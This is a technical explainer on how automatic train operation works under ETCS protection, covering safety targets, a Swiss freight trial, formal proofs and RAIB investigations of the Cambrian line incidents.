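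### Handing over and taking back control

Before the driver can engage the ATO, ETCS must be in AD mode or in full supervision, its normal mode with complete track data. It must not be commanding the emergency brake or full service brake. The ATO needs valid profiles and a known position. At a platform, the doors must be locked, the scheduled stopping time must be over, and the movement authority must be long enough for the whole train to leave the platform. Once these and a few other conditions are met, a button appears on the display. When the driver presses it, ETCS changes to AD mode.

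The driver can also engage the ATO while the train is moving. According to EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Scenarios* (2023), this doesn't require a radio connection to the ATO trackside, as long as the ATO already has valid profiles. If the trackside equipment fails later, the ATO should continue to the end of its current journey profile.

ETCS signals to the train whether AD mode is active, and the train must use this signal to enable the ATO's commands and disable the driver's power lever. If the driver pushes the lever towards power, a warning sounds and the ATO keeps driving. The driver has to take over before adding power, but can always brake, which disengages the ATO.

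The ATO can use only the service brake, and a brake command from the driver or a safety system overrides and disengages the ATO. After an ETCS emergency stop, the ATO therefore can't pull away again until the driver re-engages it, even if the brake has released.

The ATO also disengages at every scheduled stop, whether or not it stopped accurately, and the driver has to engage it again to depart. But if it stops for signalling between stations, it holds the train and sets off by itself when the movement authority allows.

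The ATO can lose a condition it needs for driving, for example when the train enters a zone where the railway has prohibited ATO. The display then shows that the ATO is disengaging, and a warning sounds. For five seconds, the ATO follows its last speed profile without applying power. If the missing condition returns within that time, the ATO resumes driving. Otherwise, it applies the full service brake until the driver takes over or the train stops. At 160 km/h, a train that keeps its speed covers 222 metres in those five seconds, and ETCS supervises it throughout.

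The documents differ on what happens when the ATO fails. EUG's scenarios require the on-board equipment to start braking if the driver doesn't respond within the reaction time. ERA's specification lists no braking command in the failure state and leaves the next steps to procedures written by the supplier and the train operator. In either case, ETCS leaves AD mode when it loses the connection to the ATO and resumes its usual warnings and service brake intervention.

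### Freight runs between Sion and Sierre

The freight trial between Sion and Sierre in Switzerland tested an early version of these rules on a difficult kind of train. *Documentation and evaluation of GoA2 freight demonstrator test results* (Köstlbacher, Jacob and Kahl, 2021) describes a 240-metre, 1,274-tonne train made up of a locomotive and 14 wagons of gravel. Alstom, AŽD, Hitachi and Siemens each supplied an ATO unit built to specifications frozen in August 2018.

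The locomotive had Baseline 2 ETCS equipment, which was not designed for ATO, so Siemens built a gateway to translate between the two. The tests ran on a line in commercial use, where passenger trains had priority. DB Cargo's test drivers could stop a test at any time.

The project defined 25 test cases, including stops 300 and 105 metres before the end of authority, to see whether the ATO's braking would conflict with the ETCS curve. It later simplified the programme and let each supplier choose which functional tests to run. The suppliers rejected a dedicated test of starting on a hill. The project also dropped a test in which the ATO would deliberately violate the braking curve, because it might have disrupted regular traffic, but the ATO still violated the curve unintentionally.

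During the test phase, ETCS applied the emergency brake seven times and the drivers intervened 110 times. Köstlbacher and colleagues conclude from the ETCS interventions that the ATO could not always stay within the permitted speed.

These totals can't be used as a failure rate for ATO over ETCS. They include runs with the locomotive alone and with the full train, made while the suppliers were still adjusting their software, and the ETCS equipment had no proper AD mode. The drivers may also have prevented some ETCS interventions by stepping in early. But the seven emergency brake applications show ETCS acting as a backstop for unfinished driving software on a real line.

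The project also measured stopping accuracy, using the positions that the ATO units reported, and compared it with the locomotive's existing automatic speed control.

| Control and train | Mean stopping error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ATO, locomotive alone | 26.3 m | 49.1 m |
| ATO, full train | 45.6 m | 109.7 m |
| Existing speed control, full train | 20 m | 5 m |

The standard deviation matters more than the mean because an operator can correct for a train that always stops about 20 metres from its mark, but not for errors that vary by 100 metres or more from one stop to the next. Some ATO stops were quite accurate, and the train itself could stop consistently, as it did under the older control.

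Much of the difficulty came from the air brakes. A freight train usually has no electrical control of the brakes on its wagons, so the ATO couldn't tell when they had all released. If it applied power too early, it could drag a wagon with locked wheels and wear flat spots into them, or even pull the train apart. The project made the ATO wait 30 seconds after the locomotive signalled that the brakes had released. On slopes, the train sometimes rolled backwards when it started.

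Other problems came from the driving software. One run with the locomotive alone produced a sawtooth speed profile because the ATO applied power only in short bursts. On a full train, the resulting lengthwise vibrations could separate or derail the train. The ATO also used more electric braking force than the rules allow, which in the worst case could derail a train, for example at a set of points. ETCS speed supervision detects neither problem. The drivers may have stepped in partly to limit the electric brake.

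The trial was more successful at connecting the equipment. After some initial problems, all four ATO units could communicate with the locomotive and control its basic driving and braking functions through the common interface. But each supplier had to tune its software to the locomotive and then to the loaded train. This would not be possible in regular service, because a freight train's length, load and rolling resistance change from trip to trip.

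### Changes since the trial

ERA's 2023 specification addresses several of the problems from the trial. Drivers were confused when the display offered automatic driving while the brake lever was still applied, because pressing the button did nothing. The specification makes the lever position a condition for engaging automatic driving, as Köstlbacher and colleagues had proposed.

It also gives brake release times for trains hauled by a locomotive. A freight train with fast-acting brakes may need 20 to 60 seconds, depending on how the brakes are controlled, and one with slow-acting brakes may need up to 120. If the train can't report how it released its brakes, the ATO should use the longest time for that type of train. To start on a steep climb, the ATO should request permission from the train to apply power against the brake, then release the brake gradually so that the train doesn't roll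 back.

The specification recommends a maximum electric braking force of 150 kN at up to 30 km/h, rising to 260 kN above 60 km/h. It presents this limit, like the release times and the hill start, as good driving practice that the ATO should follow.

In the trial, some suppliers required the driver to press the button again after a stop for signalling. Köstlbacher and colleagues thought this could be safer, because the train couldn't start without the driver noticing. ERA did not adopt this suggestion, and the 2023 rules still let the train restart by itself.

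Köstlbacher and colleagues also called for laboratory tests of the ATO and the vehicle before field trials, and for a test environment that doesn't depend on a particular supplier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) has since added test procedures for ATO equipment built to the current specifications. These procedures are meant to ensure that an ATO unit can run safely, and with acceptable performance, on any line that complies with the ETCS and ATO rules. Freight operators would also need the unit to handle a different train every day without retuning, which none of the four suppliers demonstrated in Switzerland.

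## What does the combination guarantee, and how strong is the guarantee?

Whatever traction or brake command the ATO issues, the train stays within the speed and distance limits given to ETCS, as long as ETCS itself works and five conditions hold:

- The data that ETCS holds about the track and the train are correct.
- The brakes respond to the ETCS command and deliver at least the deceleration that ETCS assumed.
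- The rails offer enough grip for that deceleration.
- ETCS is in a mode in which it supervises speed and distance, such as AD mode.
- Nothing the ATO does can disable ETCS or keep its brake command from taking effect.

These limits include ETCS tolerances, which allow a train to stop as far along as the supervised location and to exceed a speed limit by a few km/h.

The guarantee covers every possible ATO command because ETCS checks only whether the train is inside its protection envelope, the set of positions and speeds from which emergency braking would keep it within its limits. The ATO may drive well or badly inside the envelope, but when the train reaches the edge, ETCS commands the emergency brake whatever the ATO commands. This holds even under full power, because the braking calculation allows for traction cut-off.

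### The core hazard

The European specifications quantify only one part of this guarantee, the chance that ETCS itself fails. The figure comes from *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), known as SUBSET-091, published by UNISIG, an association of ETCS equipment suppliers.

Version 4.0.0 defines the ETCS core hazard as "Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". The last four words exclude cases where the limit given to ETCS is itself wrong. If someone enters a limit of 120 km/h for a bridge that can only bear trains at 80 km/h, and a train crosses at 115 km/h, the core hazard has not occurred, because ETCS enforced the limit it was given.

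The on-board equipment may cause the core hazard at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The same limit applies to all the trackside ETCS equipment that a train meets during a one-hour reference journey, which covers 260 kilometres on a high-speed line or 80 on a conventional one. UNISIG reserves about a third of each limit for errors in radio and balise transmission, leaving 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for everything else.

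Every supplier must meet the on-board limit, but the trackside limit is a reference value. A railway may accept a higher rate if its own risk assessment shows that this is safe enough, so the combined figure of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour may not apply on every line.

Suppliers have to show that they control a long list of events that could lead to the core hazard, such as ETCS measuring the speed too low, missing a balise, accepting a wrong movement authority or failing to command the brake. UNISIG's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis for TIU* (2024) covers failures at the interface between ETCS and the train. In one of them, the interface wrongly permits non-leading mode, which is meant for a locomotive that is not at the front. If the driver selects this mode, ETCS can switch out of AD mode and stop supervising the train.

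### What the figures leave out

The limits do not cover poor brake performance, outside causes such as equipment dragging under a train, or errors by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS is not designed to catch. The interlocking is also out of scope.

UNISIG sets no failure rate for incorrect data either. It requires only that the preparation of track and train data be "of a quality that is appropriate to the required safety level", and leaves each project to work out what that means. It is more specific about a few inputs. The confirmed length that a train reports to the trackside must have a quality corresponding to SIL 4, because other trains may be allowed to run up behind it. The device that detects whether the train has come apart needs at least SIL 2.

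UNISIG sets no numerical target for lost and delayed radio messages, because they depend on the quality of the radio network. Losing a message is usually harmless, since the train keeps its existing, shorter authority. But it can be dangerous if the lost message was one from the radio block centre to shorten an authority or stop a train in an emergency, and each trackside project has to deal with that risk. UNISIG also sets no rate for deliberate attacks, since nobody can estimate how often they will happen. It considers the cryptographic protection of radio messages sufficient if the railway keeps the keys secret.

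The core hazard applies only when ETCS has the information to supervise safe speed and distance. The reference conditions allow a train to spend up to 20 per cent of its time in modes without this supervision. For those modes, UNISIG defines an auxiliary hazard, in which ETCS misleads a driver who is responsible for the train's safety. Its limits are much looser than those for the core hazard. The display is allowed to show a false speed up to 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 150 years of operation, and to fail to give a warning up to 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 14 months.

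ETCS is only part of the protection. Requirement ATO-OR-048 of the ERTMS Users Group makes "national systems, rules, processes and ETCS" responsible for the safe movement of ATO trains, including when they roll backwards.

### Why the ATO's error rate drops out

If all five conditions hold, a train can exceed its limits only after ETCS has failed dangerously. There can't be more such cases than there are dangerous ETCS failures, counting each failure once even if the train exceeds several limits before anyone notices. The rate of exceedance is therefore at most the rate of ETCS failure:

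λ(exceedance) ≤ λ(ETCS)

The ATO's error rate doesn't affect this bound, only how far below it the railway stays. Suppose the ATO would break a limit once every 1,000 hours, and a dangerous ETCS failure goes unnoticed for 10 hours. About 1 per cent of ETCS failures would then coincide with an ATO error, giving 2 × 10⁻¹¹ exceedances per hour. If the ATO would instead break a limit every minute, almost every ETCS failure would lead to an exceedance, but the rate would still be no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

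This is why nobody has to show that the driving software rarely errs. What they do have to show is that its errors can't also defeat ETCS. If a fraction c of ATO errors did so, the bound would become

λ(exceedance) ≤ λ(ETCS) + c × λ(ATO)

If an ATO erred once every 100 hours and one in a million of those errors also disabled ETCS, the second term would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, five times the combined ETCS limit. A shared power supply or computer could cause this, as could vehicle logic that lets a traction command override a brake command. The ATO is not developed to a safety level, so its developers can't supply a trustworthy figure for how often it would trigger such a fault. Engineers therefore have to separate the two systems so that c is practically zero.

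The risk from brakes and rails grows in proportion to the number of emergency stops. Suppose an ATO causes one emergency stop every 1,000 hours, and in one of every 10,000 such stops the rails are too slippery for the assumed deceleration. The train could then overrun 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 50 times the combined ETCS limit.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that good driving contributes to safety even when the software has no safety rating. An ATO that keeps well inside the envelope rarely needs the emergency brake, unlike the unfinished units Köstlbacher and colleagues evaluated in Switzerland.

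### One event in a hundred years

A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 5 million train-hours a year. At the combined limit, the expected number of core hazard events is

2 × 10⁻⁹ × 5,000,000 = 0.01 per year

or one in a hundred years. The calculation counts trackside equipment separately for each train, although many trains share it, so it probably overstates the number of trackside failures.

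This result is a design target. Before the equipment enters service, a supplier calculates its failure rate from the failure rates of its components and the ways those failures can combine. The calculation doesn't cover software errors.

Experience in service can't readily confirm such a low rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that equipment has fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, a railway would need about 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure. The example fleet would take 600 years to accumulate those hours. Short's 710 million equipment-hours are less than a quarter of that.

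The 0.01 figure is also not a forecast of accidents. Some core hazard events would not cause an accident, because a train that runs slightly too fast or too far often harms nobody. Other accidents would come from causes that the figure excludes, such as wrong data, poor brakes or a signaller's mistake.

### Does the credit for an alert driver still hold?

The ETCS targets were developed for trains with drivers, and they rely on those drivers to some extent. If an on-board failure makes ETCS display incorrect information, the calculation assumes that the driver will sometimes notice. UNISIG calls this driver vigilance and considers its estimates conservative. Section 10.4 of SUBSET-091 gives the assumed chance that the driver fails:

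| What the driver has to do | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Carry out a trained action in a simple situation | 0.001 |
| Notice that ETCS is behaving in an obviously wrong way | 0.01 |
| Notice a contradiction that is clear to a driver paying normal attention | 0.1 |
| Act in a complex or pressing situation without training or procedures | 0.2 to 0.9 |

UNISIG describes the figures as a compromise between national views, and between high-speed and conventional lines. It gives no separate figures for a driver who is watching while ATO drives the train.

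For some failures, this hardly matters. If the display shows 100 km/h when the train is doing 120, a human driver might speed up, but the ATO doesn't use the display. UNISIG also lists ETCS supervision as protection against a falsely displayed speed, and that supervision continues in AD mode. Handing over to the ATO may even make this kind of failure less dangerous.

An ETCS speed measurement that is too low matters more, because the display and the supervision are then both wrong. The ATO may be wrong as well, because it gets its distance measurements from ETCS. The driver may be the only one who could notice that the train is going too fast. UNISIG's example of driver vigilance is recognising a large error in the displayed speed.

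A driver who controls the speed by hand has a reason to keep checking it. In AD mode, the driver no longer controls the speed, and ETCS silences some of its warnings. If the driver then missed a clear contradiction half the time instead of one time in ten, failures that the driver has to notice would become dangerous five times as often.

SUBSET-144, the failure analysis for ATO at GoA1 and GoA2, is the natural place for such an assessment. SUBSET-091 cites an early version, 0.1.0. ERA's *CCS TSI Application Guide* now lists version 1.0.0 as an informative specification, meant to support a common understanding of the safety analysis. Suppliers therefore cannot cite it as a binding requirement to justify the credit.

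SUBSET-091 does not establish that the credit holds when the ATO drives. It requires a new analysis wherever operating circumstances differ significantly from its assumptions, and having the driver monitor instead of drive is arguably such a difference. To keep the credit, a supplier should have evidence of how well drivers notice errors during automatic driving. Otherwise, the supplier should show that the equipment meets its target without the driver's help.

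### What mathematicians have proved

Failure rates describe how often equipment departs from its rules. Mathematical proof is needed to show that a train would stay within its limits if the equipment followed those rules perfectly.

Platzer and Quesel (2008), in *Logical verification and systematic parametric analysis in train control*, verified safety properties of a simplified ETCS. They modelled it as a hybrid program, which combines a computer's step-by-step decisions with the continuous motion of a train. The model uses symbols for quantities such as speed and braking power, so one proof covers every combination of values that meets its conditions. Their method also helps find those conditions.

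A short calculation shows how a proof can cover every ATO command at once. Suppose the protection system checks the train every ε seconds, the train can accelerate at up to A, and its brakes guarantee a deceleration of b. In the worst case, the ATO applies full power immediately after a check. By the next check, the train has covered vε + Aε²/2 and reached a speed of v + Aε. It can still stop in time if the distance left at the earlier check, d, satisfies

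d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

This condition uses the highest acceleration the ATO could cause, not its actual command. For a train at 160 km/h with A at 0.5 m/s², b at 0.7 m/s² and one second between checks, the condition requires 1,488 metres, which is 77 metres more than the braking distance alone. If the system allowed power with any less distance left, an ATO that used full power could cause an overrun.

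Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, extended the work. Using KeYmaera, a program for constructing and checking such proofs, they verified that:

- a train can always be kept within its movement authority (controllability and safety);
- the controller reacts early enough (reactivity);
- the rules still allow trains to make progress (liveness).

The last property rules out a system that is safe only because it never lets trains move. Platzer and Quesel also proved that their conditions are sharp, meaning no stricter than the model requires.

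A real controller takes measurements at intervals, and a real train is subject to wind, friction and other forces that a simple model leaves out. Platzer and Quesel identified the need to choose parameters that account for both. They proved that the protocol stays correct under disturbances to the train's motion, and that it stays safe with a PI controller, a common type of speed controller that responds to both the current speed error and the error accumulated over time.

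The proofs still depend on the model's assumptions. A proof can allow for a headwind or a weaker brake only up to a stated bound, and slippery rails can reduce braking beyond that bound. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control* (2011) criticises this line of work for using static models with few parameters, while real trains operate in a changing environment. The criticism has some force, because real ETCS braking curves depend on changing gradients, several speed bands and a position error that grows between balises.

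Later proofs use more realistic models of train physics. Symbolaris' *Verified Train Control Systems* lists a 2017 proof by Mitsch, Gario and colleagues for trains with air pressure brakes, which are especially important for freight. In a 2022 study cited in *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024), Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer verified controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion, balancing braking forces against those from the track. Other researchers now generate such safety conditions automatically. But a proof about a model doesn't show that a supplier's software implements the model correctly.

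Keeping each train within its movement authority prevents two trains from occupying the same piece of track and colliding, but only if the authorities never overlap. *Encapsulating Formal Methods within Domain Specific Languages* (2014) addresses this condition by verifying station track plans and the rules for setting routes through them. The verification assumes that the trains behave well, which ETCS is there to ensure. It applies to the real station only if the track and signalling match the plan.

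## When can ETCS protection be wrong, weak or absent?

ETCS can work as designed and still fail to protect a train, because its protection also depends on data, brakes, rails and the train's operating mode. The Cambrian lines in Wales, which have used ETCS Level 2 since 2011, have had two such failures. In 2017 the trackside stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains. In 2024 a train slid more than a kilometre past its stopping point and hit another head-on. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated both. People were driving all the trains involved, so we can only infer what an ATO would have done.

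### Errors in train and track data

The driver enters some of the data that ETCS uses. UNISIG calls the safety of ETCS "critically dependent" on the train data entered on board. Suppose a train has the brakes cut out on one bogie in eight, and the driver forgets to enter this. ETCS still uses a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², but the brakes can be relied on for only about 0.61 m/s². In an emergency stop from 160 km/h, the train would still be moving at about 57 km/h at the point where ETCS calculated it would stop.

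Wrong track data can do the same. On a descent of 1 in 56, gravity reduces the train's deceleration by about 0.175 m/s². If the track data show that stretch as level, the example train slows at 0.525 m/s² instead of 0.7 m/s² and passes its calculated stopping point at about 80 km/h.

Both examples assume that the brakes deliver only the guaranteed deceleration. They usually deliver much more, so the train stops in time despite the mistake. A wrong gradient can therefore go unnoticed for years, until a train with weak brakes or on wet rails needs the full braking distance.

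An ATO would have the same error about the brakes, because it gets its guaranteed decelerations from ETCS. A driver might feel early in the journey that the train was slowing poorly, and brake sooner from then on. An ATO could make the same adjustment only if its supplier had programmed it to compare the braking it commands with the braking it gets. It is more likely to detect an error in the gradients, because it receives them both from ETCS and in its segment profiles. Comparing the two sets could expose the error, unless both came from the same faulty survey.

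### The speed restrictions lost in 2017

Temporary speed restrictions are especially prone to error because staff add and remove them while the railway is in use. The Cambrian lines had seven in October 2017. All were near level crossings and were meant to give people enough time to see a train coming.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the failure to a software restart just after 23:00 on 19 October. The radio block centre restarted itself as a deliberate safety response, because a train had requested part of a movement authority that now belonged to another train. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the radio block centre's memory but not the permanent ones. A separate server was supposed to send the temporary restrictions again, but this time it failed to, probably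 because its database was corrupted.

Before trains could run again, the signallers had to check the restrictions on their screen against a printed list. The screen showed every restriction in place, but its information was from before the restart.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported anything missing. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but someone at a crossing with a 200-metre view of the line would have had 9 seconds' warning instead of 24.

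The radio block centre was a SIL 4 system, but the server that reloaded the restrictions was only SIL 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to catch any error in between. The check could work only if the screen got its information independently of the upload, but one part of the server's software handled both tasks. When that part stopped, the radio block centre received no restrictions and the screen received no update.

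The requirements did not explicitly call for separate data paths, and RAIB thinks the software developers probably did not know they were needed. A similar system on a French high-speed line had already been changed to keep temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo did not consider this change necessary on the Cambrian lines because it trusted the signallers' check.

RAIB made five recommendations:

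- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory safety procedure for its role as a buyer of safety-critical software.
- Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, should review how it identifies weaknesses such as shared data paths.
- Network Rail should improve how it collects and shares lessons from software failures.
- Network Rail and Hitachi should preserve the data needed to investigate failures. Staff restoring the service in 2017 had deleted the database that might have confirmed the cause.
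- Hitachi should provide a SIL 4 technical solution for restoring speed restrictions after a restart.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), written for the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), recorded that recommendation for a technical solution as closed in March 2024, more than four years after the investigation report.

An ATO with a separate, intact list of speed restrictions in its journey profile would have kept to 30 km/h, even though ETCS allowed 80 km/h. If its list had come from the failed server, it would have driven at 80 km/h.

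A driver supervising the ATO might not have caught the error either. Drivers on the Cambrian lines are supposed to read about restrictions in a weekly notice and report any that are missing from the display, but only one of four drivers did so. RAIB suggests that drivers may rely on the ETCS display over what they remember from the notice. Four drivers are too few to estimate a rate, but the case is a reason not to count on human vigilance as a second layer of protection.

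### Slippery rails at Talerddig

On the evening of 21 October 2024, a westbound train was due to stop in the passing loop at Talerddig so that an eastbound train could pass. The table shows the westbound train's approach, with figures from RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026).

| Position relative to the intended stop | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 m before | 125 km/h | The driver shuts off power |
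| 730 m before | 94 km/h | The driver selects the middle of three brake steps, after two lighter applications |
| 640 m before | 91 km/h | ETCS commands the full service brake |
| 500 m before | 80 km/h | ETCS commands the emergency brake |
| At the stopping point | 54 km/h | The train passes the end of its movement authority |
| 190 m beyond | 33 km/h | The train leaves the loop and enters the single line |
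| 1,080 m beyond | 39 km/h | The train hits the eastbound train |

One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries.

ETCS detected the excess speed and commanded the brakes twice. The second command added no braking force because the emergency brake on these trains is no stronger than the full service brake. Either brake should slow the train at about 0.88 m/s² on good rails, which would have stopped it from 80 km/h in about 280 metres. In the loop, the train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s². At those rates it needed 630 to 850 metres to stop, but only 500 metres were available.

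The rails were too slippery for the train to brake at 0.88 m/s². On level track, that rate requires a coefficient of friction between wheel and rail of at least 0.09 (0.88 divided by gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s²). RAIB estimates that the coefficient peaked at about 0.06 on the approach and 0.035 on most of the descent beyond the loop, where the train did not slow at all. British industry guidance classes values from 0.05 to 0.09 as low, but typical of an autumn morning.

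#### A hidden fault in the sander

The automatic sander, which drops sand on the rails to restore grip when the wheels slide, did not work, probably because of electrical faults. Investigators found no defect in the brakes. The driver had a manual emergency sander but did not use it. According to RAIB's simulations, a working automatic sander would have prevented the accident.

Staff had tested the automatic sander the day before, and it had discharged sand. But the test button used a different electrical circuit from the one that operates the sander during braking, so the test could not reveal the faults. They could have gone unnoticed for up to two weeks, until the next depot examination. Neither the driver nor ETCS received any indication that the sander was out of order.

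#### A failure rate used for the wrong purpose

The braking calculations for the Cambrian lines assumed normal adhesion. In its design document, Network Rail relied on drivers to "adapt their driving style" when rails were very slippery. ETCS can allow for poor adhesion by changing a factor in its braking calculations, but the Department for Transport agreed that the Cambrian installation did not need this function.

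The railway also reduced the space for an overrun. Passenger trains had 81 metres beyond the stopping point at Talerddig, compared with the usual 180. The project had obtained an exemption on the grounds that ETCS supervises trains continuously. Its seven-page overrun risk assessment covered the whole route but did not consider the steep descent and poor grip beyond the loop. The assessment cited the ETCS limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ exceedances per hour.

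That limit doesn't cover a train that slides after ETCS has correctly commanded the brakes. The project had therefore used a failure rate for the protection equipment as if it were an overrun rate for the train. RAIB lists a mismatch between the safety assumptions for the signalling and those for the trains as a possible underlying factor. It recommends that Network Rail review the use of simple overrun assessments on the Cambrian lines and improve overrun protection in future train control systems.

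RAIB had already given this warning in 2007, when it recommended that Network Rail review its assumptions about low adhesion under ERTMS. The regulator reported in 2014 that Network Rail had done so.

ETCS did not stop the eastbound train either, because its movement authority was still valid. The trackside had no function to stop it automatically when the westbound train overran. The signaller, who did not realise that the westbound train was still moving, told the eastbound driver to continue to the end of the authority.

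#### Would an ATO have stopped?

The speed limit on the approach falls from 130 km/h to 115, 95 and then 50 within about a kilometre. RAIB found that warnings for one restriction could hide the first warnings for the next. An ATO would have avoided this one difficulty of the driver's, because it does not rely on the display and could have planned for all the restrictions in advance.

Earlier braking alone might have prevented the collision. In one simulation without sand, the driver kept the light brake on instead of releasing it to coast, and the train stopped about 30 metres past the marker, still inside the loop. An ATO that braked this early would probably have had a similar result.

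But AD mode also allows an ATO to brake later than a human driver. If it had done so here, the train would have reached the slippery rails faster and with less distance left. The journey profile can include a warning about poor adhesion, but only if someone has identified it. No driver had reported the conditions, because none had thought them exceptional enough for that location.

### When sliding wheels mislead ETCS

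Poor grip also makes it harder to measure a train's speed and position. When a train accelerates on slippery rails, its wheels can turn faster than the train is moving. The speed measured from them is then too high, which usually makes ETCS intervene early. When a train brakes, its wheels can turn too slowly or lock, which is more dangerous because the train is then faster and further ahead than measured.

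Wheel slide protection limits sliding but doesn't eliminate it. A little sliding can clean the rail and improve grip for the wheels behind. RAIB gives 15 per cent as a typical difference between wheel speed and train speed.

If ETCS relied on one such wheel without correction, it would measure 68 km/h when the train was travelling at 80 km/h. It would also underestimate the braking distance by about 28 per cent, because that distance depends on the square of the speed. Over 500 metres, it would undercount the distance travelled by 75 metres, while the standard position allowance of 5 metres plus 5 per cent covers only 30 metres.

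ETCS therefore needs other sensors and a way to detect sliding. Trains on the Cambrian lines also use Doppler radar, which measures speed without relying on the wheels. RAIB describes the allowance for the remaining position error as a virtual length added to both ends of the train.

Near a stop, a large allowance can put the virtual front of the train past the end of the movement authority while the real front is still short of it. To avoid needless emergency braking, ETCS tolerates this as long as the virtual front stays within the space provided for an overrun.

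If the measured distance is too short, the ATO will brake too late and ETCS will also intervene too late. A driver may notice from a landmark that the train is further along than expected. But an ATO that brakes gently can make the wheels less likely to slide in the first place.

### Modes with less supervision

A railway can't keep every train in Full Supervision. For example, it has to move trains after equipment failures and sometimes send a train onto track that another train already occupies. Other ETCS modes allow these movements by leaving more to the driver.

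| Mode | What ETCS supervises | What it leaves to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Full Supervision | Speed and distance, using complete track data | Driving within the limits |
| On Sight | Speed and distance, on track that may be occupied | Stopping short of trains and obstacles |
| Staff Responsible | A general speed limit and sometimes a maximum distance | Checking that the route is safe and keeping to local speed limits |
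| Isolation | Nothing | All control of speed and distance |

A movement authority in On Sight mode does not mean that the track is clear. In Staff Responsible mode, a train can stay within the general speed limit and still be going too fast for a particular curve or set of points. When ETCS is isolated, it cannot intervene at all. Its display is also off, so trains on the Cambrian lines have a separate speedometer.

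Railways often need these modes when something has already gone wrong. After the speed restrictions disappeared in 2017, signallers and drivers kept trains moving with verbal and written instructions until the system was working again that afternoon. Such procedures can be safe, but ETCS provides less protection if someone makes a mistake.

Drivers with permission can also use the override function to pass the end of a movement authority. UNISIG sets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in six years of operation, on how often ETCS may fail to show that override is active.

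The ATO is not allowed to drive in On Sight or Staff Responsible mode, or when ETCS is isolated, so its errors can't directly cause an accident in those conditions. But the driver has to take over when conditions are unusual, perhaps after a long period of automatic driving. In its Talerddig investigation, RAIB noted that people find it harder to remember actions they rarely perform, which may help explain why the driver did not use the emergency sander. For the same reason, drivers of automated trains would need regular practice in manual driving.

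### What the ATO and ETCS share

The ATO gets its position data, braking values and speed limits from ETCS, so it can't independently check any of them.

The two functions may also share hardware. A supplier that runs both on one computer has to show that the ATO software can't overwrite the ETCS software's data, use up its processing time or crash it.

It is not always obvious who is responsible for the connections that carry brake commands. UNISIG does not standardise the physical boundary between the on-board ETCS equipment and the vehicle, and the components that adapt one to the other may belong to either side, depending on the project. The supplier has to define where its equipment ends, and someone has to check the safety of everything beyond that point. On the Cambrian lines, the server that lost the speed restrictions was outside the standard ETCS architecture, so the body that certified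 the system did not have to assess in detail how the server worked.

#### Two descriptions of the same track

The infrastructure manager has to keep the ETCS track data and the ATO's segment profiles consistent because neither the train operator nor the ATO supplier controls both sources. The table shows what could happen if a speed limit were wrong in one or both.

| Error | Likely result |
|---|---|
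| Too high for the ATO, correct in ETCS | ETCS keeps the train within the limit, possibly with the emergency brake |
| Too low for the ATO, correct in ETCS | The train is slow and may run late |
| Correct for the ATO, too high in ETCS | The ATO keeps the train safe, but ETCS would not stop it from speeding |
| Too high for both | The train may run too fast without any intervention |

When only the ETCS limit is too high, good automatic driving can hide the error because the train still runs at the right speed every day. The missing protection shows only when the ATO makes a mistake or a driver takes over and trusts the display.

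The infrastructure manager could produce both descriptions from a single database. This would prevent many inconsistencies, but an error in the database would appear in both. Comparing the descriptions finds copying errors, but finding a wrong measurement requires a check against the railway itself or an independent record.

### Attacks on the ATO and on ETCS

An attacker who controlled only the ATO could delay trains, make them miss platforms or provoke emergency braking, but could not make a train exceed its ETCS limits as long as ETCS was unaffected and the other conditions held. Repeated emergency braking would still be dangerous on slippery rails, and the attacker could time it to do the most harm.

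An attack on ETCS could remove its protection. A forged movement authority could send a train onto occupied track, and false track data could let it run too fast. However, an attacker would have to get past the cryptographic protection on radio messages to forge them.

An attacker can block messages without the keys, which is dangerous when the blocked message withdraws a train's permission to move. To guard against lost messages, UNISIG suggests requiring the train to acknowledge messages and monitoring the radio connection.

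If an attacker gave ETCS a false movement authority, a driver relying on the display could follow it just as ATO would, so automatic driving would make little difference. A driver might see a train ahead and brake, though often too late at main-line speeds. But ATO adds another trackside system and another data connection, which attackers could use to try to reach ETCS, so the railway has to protect the boundary between ATO and ETCS against deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults.

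## Which dangers does ETCS not supervise, and who handles them?

A train can stay within the permitted speed and movement authority that ETCS enforces and still hurt someone. It can hit a car on the line, open its doors beyond the end of a platform or drag a trapped passenger along. ERA's glossary entry *Automatic driving mode* (2023) says ETCS provides "full protection against overspeed and overrun" while the ATO drives, and mentions no other danger.

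At GoA2, the driver, the vehicle's own equipment and the operating rules deal with the other dangers:

| Danger | How it could arise | What ETCS does | Remaining barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle or person on the track | A tree falls, or someone trespasses | Stops the train only if someone reports the danger and the signaller acts | Fences, driver's lookout |
| Road vehicle on a level crossing | The crossing fails, or a car gets stuck | Responds to a reported crossing failure, but does not detect the car | Crossing equipment, driver |
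| Passenger caught by a closing door | The ATO closes the doors during boarding | Nothing | Door obstacle detection, driver |
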